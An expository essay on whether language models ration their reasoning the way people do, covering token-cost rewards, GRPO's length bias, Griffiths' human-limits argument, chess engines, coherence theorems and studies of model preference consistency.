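De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on the value of computation itself:

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z).

In this formula, *x* is the question, *y* is the correct answer and *z* is the chain of reasoning. The model assigns probability π(y | x) to the correct answer without the reasoning and π(y | z, x) with it. The first two terms together measure how much the reasoning helped. The length of the reasoning in tokens is l(z), and γ is the penalty per token.

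The researchers sampled four chains for each question, kept those with an above-average reward for that question, and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this for five rounds. The term log π(y | x) is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which ones they keep. The method therefore ranks chains by the log probability of the correct answer minus a penalty for length. This is close to penalising length at a fixed rate, except that success is graded instead of simply right or wrong.

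However, because the reward uses the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, it can justify more extra tokens for a smaller gain in accuracy. If a longer chain raises the probability from 1% to 10%, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3. If a longer chain on another question raises it from 40% to 90%, the gain is only 0.8. The reward therefore justifies almost three times as many extra tokens in the first case, although accuracy rises by 9 percentage points rather than 50. An agent trying to get as many answers right as possible would value the second gain more. Discarding chains that lead to wrong answers, an option that De Sabbata and colleagues mention, would reduce this distortion.

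They compared the method with STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning chains that led to correct answers and does not penalise it for using more tokens. A question counted as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | Reduction on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | STaR | 47.4% | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
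| 3 billion parameters | With a price | 50.1% | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | STaR | 61.9% | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | With a price | 63.5% | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |

The token penalty shortened the models' reasoning without reducing accuracy. In the smaller model it also made the reasoning more selective, cutting it by 44% on easy questions and 26% on hard ones. In the larger model it cut both by 31%, so that model wrote less without becoming more selective. The STaR models had no token penalty and already wrote about a third less on easy questions, so writing more on harder problems isn't evidence of scarcity. De Sabbata and colleagues used a single penalty of 0.1 in their main experiments, so the results don't show whether changing it would change the models' behaviour as the theory requires.

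Later work has tried to estimate more directly where longer reasoning helps. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that extra reasoning affects accuracy mainly on questions a model solves only some of the time. This agrees with the theory, in which problems of middling difficulty get the most effort. The paper's training method, CARE, compares sampled answers to each question to estimate whether longer or shorter ones do better, and adjusts the length reward accordingly. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 4% with 37% less reasoning.

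*DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the value of computation to a world model, a system that predicts the results of possible actions. It uses the one-step rule with a penalty for each internal update. The system can revise each prediction up to four times, and continues as long as the estimated gain exceeds a threshold. This estimate doesn't use the reward for the task, so it is only a proxy for the improvement in the final decision. Other researchers make the choice of computation an explicit part of the agent without changing the training. Such an agent may compute more, because better judgement about what to compute can make more computing worthwhile. The one in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) did better than its counterparts on four benchmarks, but it also used more of its computing allowance.

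### Why wrong answers can grow longer

What a model learns depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward, even when the reward is well designed. The algorithm turns each answer's score into changes in the probability of individual tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that a common way of doing this favours long wrong answers.

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an "advantage":

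A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. GRPO divides the advantage of answer *i*, A<sub>i</sub>, by the answer's length, L<sub>i</sub>, so each token has a weight of roughly A<sub>i</sub> / L<sub>i</sub> in the update, leaving aside some safeguards against large changes.

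Suppose half the answers in a group are right. The mean reward and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so every right answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The table compares GRPO with a version that divides by a fixed number, here 1,000, regardless of the answer's length.

| Answer | Length | Push per token when dividing by length | Push per token when dividing by 1,000 |
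|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 10,000 tokens | −0.0001 | −0.001 |
| Right | 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Right | 10,000 tokens | +0.0001 | +0.001 |

GRPO discourages each token in the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token in the short one. Those tokens include every point where the model continued when it could have stopped, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. Among right answers, short ones receive more encouragement per token. Scarcity would also favour short right answers, but it would make long failures worse than short ones.

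A penalty for length in the reward does little to correct this, because GRPO divides the penalty by length as well. If a group contains two right answers and one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens each, plus a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.00001 per token, the rewards are 0.99, 0.99, −0.01 and −0.10, with an average of 0.4675. The short wrong answer falls 0.4775 below the average and the long one 0.5675 below it. After division by length, each token in the short wrong answer is still discouraged 8.4 times as strongly as each token in the long one, compared with 10 times without the length penalty.

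The bias can also make a model appear to ration its thinking as people do. It shortens answers to easy questions, which the model mostly gets right, and lengthens answers to hard ones, which it mostly gets wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this connection between accuracy and length. A researcher who saw only the average lengths might conclude that the model had learned to save its effort for hard problems, when the bias had just made its wrong answers longer. If every answer to a question is wrong, though, they all have the same reward and the advantage is zero. The bias therefore acts directly only on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

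To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the answer's length or the standard deviation. Answers grew longer under both as the rewards improved, so the bias doesn't explain all the growth. But only the GRPO answers kept growing after the improvement slowed. Wrong answers were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. The researchers found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of an older algorithm, PPO, whose original formula doesn't include it.

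Other researchers have since confirmed the direction of the bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gave the same explanation, and found that a simpler training method also lengthened outputs when it used wrong answers as well as right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a small model trained with GRPO. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) attributed the early growth in the length of its models' responses entirely to discouraging low-scoring answers, although there dividing by the standard deviation magnified the effect.

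The size of the bias is less certain. In a small test of 100 grade-school problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that early GRPO training lengthened wrong answers by 5%, from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* considers the effect on GRPO minor, because the opposing effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel out. It found a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO, where right answers dominate and responses become shorter. The bias exists but probably doesn't explain most of the length of modern reasoning traces.

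### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has published the reward and the algorithm behind R1-Zero, so outsiders can see that the reward did not penalise token use. They know much less about the leading commercial models. Developers charge by the token and offer effort settings, so they have a motive to control length, and published research gives them many ways to do so. That research doesn't show which of these methods, if any, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used for their current flagship models, how large any length penalty was, whether it applied to wrong answers, or whether the training algorithm divided by length.

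Effort settings don't answer these questions. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was trained to write traces of different lengths at its low, medium and high settings. A model can learn to follow such a setting without learning to judge whether more thinking is worthwhile. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that changing the setting does not affect how closely a model's effort matches people's.

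Short traces don't prove that a model was trained with a penalty on length. A cap on tokens can shorten them, and so can greater skill, because a capable model may need fewer steps. Models can also copy trace lengths from worked examples, without any penalty. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with longer demonstrations. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes the work of another team, which blames training examples for the opposite pattern because people usually assemble them without explicit rules for how much thinking a problem deserves.

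### From a price to human-like behaviour

If a developer does apply the same penalty to every token, in right and wrong answers alike, training should push the model towards the best policy for that penalty, as it did in the maze. But the model learns this policy for one penalty and one range of problems. The people who predicted bus departures adjusted their effort when the experimenters changed the penalties for time and error. Training with a single penalty gives a model no incentive to learn how to respond to another, so it might go on writing as before if the penalty became ten times as large. A developer could address this by varying the penalty during training and telling the model its size each time.

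Whether the result looks human then depends on the problems. This part of the argument is strong, because some problems need more steps than others, whoever solves them. A long route has more moves to plan, and a puzzle with more variables has more possibilities to rule out. But this shared structure can make AI systems resemble people without any scarcity. A model with no penalty for using tokens will still write more when a solution has more steps, and so would a person with unlimited time. The maze results fit this explanation, since distance predicted people's thinking times better than the network's decisions to plan did.

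Researchers could separate the two explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without a penalty on token use and comparing both with people. If scarcity matters, the penalised model should behave more like people in ways that the number of steps can't explain, such as abandoning problems it is unlikely to solve. De Sabbata and colleagues compared models trained with and without such a penalty, but they didn't include people. Their larger model cut its reasoning by the same proportion on easy and hard questions, which suggests that a penalty can make a model reason less without making it more selective about which questions get more reasoning.

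## The view that different limits produce different economies

A penalty on tokens could make a model perfectly selective and still leave it thinking quite unlike a person. Economising means saving what is scarce, and a language model and a human brain are short of different things. An efficient model might therefore use resources freely where an efficient person would save them, and vice versa.

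Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape human minds. People have limited time, so they must learn from what one lifetime offers, and sometimes from very few examples, because some experiences, such as meeting a tiger, are too dangerous to repeat many times. They also have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines need not share these limits, since developers can collect more data, add hardware and copy a trained network as often as they like.

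Griffiths derives human abilities from these limits. Learners with little data need good inductive biases, which are the factors, apart from the data, that steer them towards a conclusion. Thinkers with little computation break problems into subgoals. People need language and teaching because they cannot copy their thoughts to one another.

His clearest example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to find the shortest solution from every starting position. None takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. Which method is more efficient depends on whether the solver needs to save moves or memory.

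### Memory

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about four items, by the estimate Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) use in *Bias by Necessity*. A model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, holds many thousands of tokens. The model's reasoning also goes into this window, which *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares to the notebook a person uses for mathematics.

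Suppose someone is choosing between four flats and knows ten facts about each. Forty facts won't fit into the four places in working memory, so an efficient person without paper compares the flats on two or three important features and drops the worst ones early. A model could write a 20-token note on every fact, using 800 tokens. At a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the notes are worth writing if they raise the chance of the best choice by more than 0.8 percentage points. An efficient model would then consider every fact, which wouldn't work for a person doing it in their head. A person with a pencil could do the same, though slowly, so part of the difference comes from having somewhere to write notes.

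### One train of thought or many

People generally follow one line of deliberate thought at a time, while a provider can run many copies of a model on the same question. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success and a success is easy to recognise. A person who tries up to ten times, stopping at the first success, makes about 4.5 attempts on average. A model can start all ten at once. Both have an 89% chance of solving the problem. The model does more than twice as much work on average but finishes in the time of one attempt.

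If saving time matters more than saving computation, the model's apparently wasteful method is better. The person should try the most promising approach first and quickly abandon one that is failing, because every attempt delays the next. The model's parallel attempts also use tokens, but they don't delay each other, so it has less reason to rank approaches or stop failing ones early. When nobody can check the answers, the system can choose one by a vote among the copies, as in the earlier sampling example. With parallel attempts, the length of one trace badly understates the total thinking.

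Copying also removes much of the communication problem, because developers can transfer data or the state of a computation directly between machines. Copies that exchange only written messages face a limit closer to the human one, and might need to divide labour and explain themselves as people do.

### A lifetime or a corpus

Griffiths estimates that a person has well under a million hours of experience to learn from. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens. If each token were a word, a person speaking nonstop at 150 words a minute would take over 5,000 years to say them all. An agent with this much experience can recall many answers that a person has to work out. It should therefore think briefly about common problems and longer about rare ones, even when both take the same number of steps to solve.

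McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found signs of this in o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, the model decoded messages in which every letter had moved 13 places through the alphabet, a common cipher on the internet, or 12 places, a rare one. In another, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words or, unusually, from the second letters. It used far more tokens on the rare version of both tasks, although its accuracy was nearly the same (100% and 99.9% for the acronyms). A person counting through the alphabet should find 12 places no harder than 13. On three other pairs of tasks, however, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

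The model also wrote more when the correct answer was an improbable string of words. People find familiar material easier too, so people and the model may well follow the same rule. They would still spend their effort on different problems, because different things are familiar to them.

### Fatigue

People tire, so effort spent on one problem can leave less for the next. An efficient person therefore saves hard work for when they are fresh, and may skip a difficult question to keep enough energy for later ones. This reason for saving effort doesn't apply to a model that starts each question with the same network and an empty context.

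Within a single trace, though, longer reasoning can make the answer worse. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never catches a mistake, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a chain of 300 steps only 5%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the errors to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism the network uses to draw on earlier text, while others attribute them to the difficulty of the steps.

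This is the closest a model comes to fatigue, but rest would not help. An efficient model would instead start again from a short summary or hand the calculation to an ordinary program.

### Who pays for a long answer

A person who thinks too long loses their own time, but when a model thinks too long, the user waits and usually pays, and the provider may earn more. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this arrangement can lead models to think too much, even in a competitive market.

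In their example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and a provider sets its price 25% above its costs. The provider can run its model with little reasoning or a lot. The table shows the amounts per query.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
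| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The user prefers the low setting, which also gives the larger combined gain, but the provider makes four times as much profit on the high setting. Its only rival offers the user a gain of at most $0.38, so the provider can choose the high setting without losing the user. If the rival offered $0.70, the provider would have to return to the low setting.

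In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and open-ended questions, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that such a market could be up to 19% inefficient. They assume that more computing always increases the provider's profit per query. A flat monthly subscription would reverse this incentive, because every extra token would reduce the provider's profit.

A person working alone puts in the effort of thinking and gets the benefit. For a model, the best amount of thinking may be different for the user, for the provider and for the two together. A long reasoning trace could be irrational for the user but in the provider's interest. This split would make the model's economy of thinking different from a person's even if the model had a human memory and tired like a human.

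### Three ways to search a chess position

Chess lets researchers compare several of these differences on one problem. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a match between Stockfish and DeepMind's AlphaZero and compares both programs with a human grandmaster.

| Player | Positions examined | How it judges a position |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, a conventional engine | About 60 million a second | A quick formula that people wrote and tuned |
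| AlphaZero, a neural-network engine | About 60,000 a second | A large network trained on games against itself |
| Human grandmaster | Hundreds per move | Judgement from years of play and study |

The human figure is per move, not per second. A grandmaster who examines 300 positions in three minutes looks at fewer than two a second.

Stockfish does very little computation on each position, so it can examine an enormous number of them. Its formula for evaluating positions is crude, but the search makes up for this by following lines until their consequences become clear. AlphaZero does much more computation on each position and judges it better as a result. Its network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win, and the search favours moves that look good but that it has not yet explored much. A grandmaster relies even more on judgement, because a brain cannot examine thousands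 of positions before the clock runs out.

In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. The website chess24 reported that it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it examined one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. It fell behind with a thirtieth of the time. These ratios exaggerate the saving in computation, because running a large network takes far more arithmetic than applying a formula, and AlphaZero had four specialised chips that Stockfish did not. AlphaZero had also done much of its work beforehand. Training the first version took 5,000 such chips just to generate practice games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Every copy of the network benefits from that practice, whereas each human player has to start again.

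The example also supports the opposite view. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like", and Stockfish later moved in the same direction. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that on one computer, Stockfish 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second, while version 12, which judges positions with a neural network, examined about 4.6 million.

Even conventional search depends on shortcuts. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle with a forced checkmate 30 half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn). Stockfish 14 didn't find it until its search reached a nominal depth of 37, because its rules of thumb made it search the unpromising-looking line less deeply. A fast searcher can therefore overlook a good move for much the same reason a person does, though at a depth few people would reach.

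### Limits that belong to the problem

All three players search selectively because chess has too many continuations for anyone to examine them all. That limit comes from the game, and adding computers doesn't remove it. The proofs that dividing thinking time perfectly between problems is intractable in general also apply to any solver. Parallel copies also don't help much if each step of a solution needs the result of the one before, so an efficient person and an efficient model would both have to take the steps in order.

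This is the best reply to Griffiths's argument, and it restricts how different the two economies can be. But some evidence that people and models share limits doesn't show that the limits come from the problem. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning harms models on six kinds of task where verbal thinking makes people do worse.

| Task | Effect on models | Suggested explanation |
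|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from an artificial grammar | Mostly worse | The pattern is hard to put into words |
| Recognising a face | Worse | Words describe faces poorly |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Slower learning | Explaining favours broad rules |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Generally better | Models know formal logic, unlike most participants |
| Judging tilted glasses of water | About the same | Models cannot imagine the movement |
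| Combining many features in a decision | Often better | Models have more room in memory |

On the grammar task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. The researchers had expected models to share the failures that come from language but not those that come from human memory or training, and the results broadly agree. But a system that recognised faces without words would avoid the problem, so the shared limit comes from reasoning in language. Limits of this kind make people and models alike only as long as models think in language.

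Wu, Guo and Yiu argue more broadly that some order effects are unavoidable in most language models because the models read from left to right, which lets early text influence how they process everything after it. They think people have similar biases because working memory also handles information in sequence. They prove only that order matters for some inputs, not that the effect is large, and their proof relies on a design that engineers could change.

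They predicted that the position of an anchor would shift people's answers by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and they reported a shift of 0.52 among 289 participants. The averages and spreads they give imply a shift of about 0.79, which is in the predicted direction but well above the predicted range.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) offer better support for the reply. They gave people and models a new word-analogy task in which similar meanings interfered with the correct answer. The interference hurt the performance of both, and it led people to reason one step at a time. Separating parts that are easily confused may help any solver, regardless of its memory.

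### Findings that would favour each side

Researchers could test the two views by changing one resource at a time. If different limits produce different economies, people who can write notes should consider more features and rely less on subgoals, while a model with a very small context should consider fewer features and rely more on subgoals. A model's effort should depend on how common a task was in its training data, even among tasks with the same number of steps. A run of exhausting questions should change how people approach the next one, but not how a model does.

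If the reply is right, much of the likeness should survive such changes. People and models should still slow down in the same places on newly invented tasks that neither has practised, because the steps depend on each other in the same way for both. Giving the model more memory or more parallel attempts should barely change which problems take it longest.

Griffiths also describes a space probe that has to act on its own, with little power and a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth. The two views make nearly the same prediction about this machine. It faces many of the human limits at once, so he expects it to have characteristics similar to people's. Researchers could build simpler agents of this kind and add the limits one by one. If the agents didn't become more humanlike as the limits accumulated, that would cast doubt on Griffiths's explanation.

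## The view that capable systems approach optimal choice

Griffiths expects machines to become more like people as their limits accumulate. By the same reasoning, other theorists expect that as developers remove a system's limits, its choices will move past human-style compromises and towards those of the ideal agent, which uses no resources in deciding.

The sampling example shows how this could happen without any change in the rule the agent follows. With a penalty of 0.05 per sample, the agent does best with one sample and picks the right option 70% of the time. If cheaper computing cuts the penalty to 0.001, the best fixed number of samples rises to 31 and accuracy to 99%. Better judgement has a similar effect, because the agent needs fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. The agent still weighs accuracy against the penalty for sampling, but someone who saw only its choices could hardly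 tell it from the ideal agent.

The example assumes that the agent has one clear goal. An agent with conflicting preferences could think for as long as it liked and still choose badly. The best-known argument for the third view is that capable systems will get rid of such conflicts.

### Preferences that lose money

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it is in Chicago and will pay $1 to move to any city it likes better. It pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. It now has $3 less and is willing to go round again. Economists call this a money pump. An agent that ranked the cities from best to worst would stop paying once it reached its favourite.

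In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents. Inconsistent agents already face pressure from competitors and natural selection, but only to fix weaknesses that somebody is exploiting. A system that can examine and rewrite itself could find and remove weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

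Omohundro added in the talk that the system has a reason to remove all its irrationalities only if doing so is "not too expensive in terms of resources". This brings his claim close to resource rationality, because a repair is worth making only if it prevents a loss larger than the resources it uses. A system that loses $3 a year through a conflict in its preferences shouldn't spend $1,000 to fix it.

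### What the theorems prove

The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
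- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C, provided the chance of C is small enough.

Money-pump arguments are separate from the theorem. Anyone who uses the theorem to conclude that capable systems will maximise expected utility must also show that breaking any of its conditions exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and that capable systems will avoid such losses.

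Bales (2023) finds in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the first of these steps fails for continuity. An agent that refuses any risk of C, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it, and will pay the same to avoid a 0.0001% chance. This may be a poor use of a penny, but it isn't a certain loss.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues against completeness. He gives the example of an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the dollar, so it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

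Such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. With the rule, it keeps the album after the first swap. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. The agent escapes the money pump even though, by the theorem, nobody can describe it as maximising expected utility.

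Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences don't form a cycle, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can plan for them. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the agent travelling between the three cities. The policy also requires the agent to use memory to keep track of what it has turned down. Still, the proof shows that an agent can avoid certain losses without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

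Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground could have a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch and 0 to anything else. An observer therefore can't predict anything about what a system will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility, unless the observer also knows something about its utility function.

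Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the argument can make some kinds of behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to evening-only access. The user now pays $1 a week more than at the start for classes they can't attend. Some odd utility function would justify these choices, but if the assistant wants to save the user money, it has a reason to change. Its developers also have a reason to change it, and its competitors have an advantage if it stays the same. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong these pressures are. People have faced them for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent.

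Bales argues that these pressures may be weak. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle like the one between the three cities even when every member's own preferences are consistent. These companies survive in highly competitive markets, perhaps because rivals rarely get the chance to run a money pump on them. People who want to exploit an agent usually have easier methods, such as deceiving it or using knowledge it lacks. Developers might therefore do better to improve a system's knowledge of finance than to make its preferences perfectly consistent.

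Bales ends up with the weaker claim that development will push AI systems towards consistency, most of all in situations they meet often and where somebody is likely to exploit them. This is the most defensible form of the argument, but it implies only that systems will become more consistent, and a system could do so for years and still be far from the ideal.

### An ideal that no machine can compute

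Computation limits how closely any system can approach optimal choice. An agent that describes the world with 300 yes-or-no features distinguishes 2<sup>300</sup> possible states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. To calculate an action's expected utility directly, it would have to add up a term for every state. Shortcuts exist for problems with a convenient structure, but no known method is fast on all problems. Bales explains that an agent that only acts *as if* it had done the sum still faces this difficulty, because something must produce the right choices.

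In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a formal ideal. AIXI learns about an unknown environment by considering every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all these programs, assuming that it will go on choosing in the same way.

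No computer can run AIXI. To find out whether a program fits the observations, AIXI would have to run it, and some programs never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. Hutter also defined a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. This version is computable, but each extra bit of program length doubles the work. For programs of up to 100 bits, about 13 characters of ordinary text, it would have to consider more than 10<sup>30</sup> candidates at every step.

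These results apply to brains as much as to data centres, so they don't show which of the two is closer to the ideal. An agent that uses 20 features instead of 300 has only about a million states to consider, and a computer, unlike a person, can add up a million terms in a fraction of a second. The computer still isn't an ideal agent, because it ignores everything the 20 features leave out, but it will choose better than a person on many problems. For example, computers can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in 20 moves or fewer, while the fastest people need around 50.

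Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adds that people may be unable to see a capable system's remaining flaws. If a powerful system's choices go in circles because avoiding this is too hard to compute, people won't notice the circles either, and may as well treat its preferences as consistent. This helps anyone predicting the system from outside, but the argument depends on what people can detect as well as on how the system chooses.

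Greater capability can also create new opportunities for inconsistency. Bales points out that a more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. Users are also likely to give a more capable system harder problems, and it could ration its thinking heavily on those even after becoming nearly optimal at everything they had asked of it before.

### Do preferences become more consistent?

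Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether larger language models have more consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated each comparison several times in both orders.

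They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The model's probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal curve. If the gap equals the square root below the line, for example, the probability is 84%. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more the model behaves like an agent with a single scale of value.

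The fit improved with scale, and circular preferences became rarer. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 1% would leave about 207,000 cycles, each an opportunity for a money pump.

Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as the theory requires. This held even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The preferences therefore carry over to open-ended choices, though with many exceptions.

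One of the study's own results is evidence against this view. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum in 1 to 60 months. As models grew, their answers fit a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. People's choices also tend to follow a hyperbolic curve. An agent with such a curve might value a dollar *n* months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) dollars today. It would take $1,000 now over $1,300 in six months, because the later sum is worth only $812.50 to it. But it would prefer $1,300 in 30 months, worth $325 to it today, to $1,000 in 24 months, worth $294. If it uses the same curve two years later, it will prefer the $1,000, so a trader could charge it once to switch to the later sum and again to switch back. An exponential curve never causes such reversals. The researchers didn't check whether their models actually reversed their choices,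 and they left out models whose answers were too erratic to give a curve.

The design may also make preferences look tidier than they are. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, and the researchers didn't use Thornley's test of improving one option slightly. They asked each question in both orders to cancel out a habit of picking the first option, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent even though its choices depended entirely on the order. Consistency may also come from the training text, since a model could reproduce a consistent ranking from that text without working anything out. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data explain why larger models' preferences grow more alike.

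The study gives fairly good evidence that larger models rank outcomes more consistently. Its main limitation for the question of how models ration their thinking is that the answers were one letter long, so it doesn't show how well larger models decide when a choice takes a long chain of reasoning.

### Which errors remain

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer reasoning. They asked whether models fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different mistakes on different attempts. They divided each model's error into two parts:

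error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that comes from inconsistency between attempts. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. The table shows this measure for a question with four possible answers, using a squared-error version in which a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2.

| The model's answers over many attempts | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
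|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A random guess each time | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise a random wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Right 95% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence was higher on the questions where models reasoned longest. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were considerably less consistent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

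The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their bias (consistent error) shrank much faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

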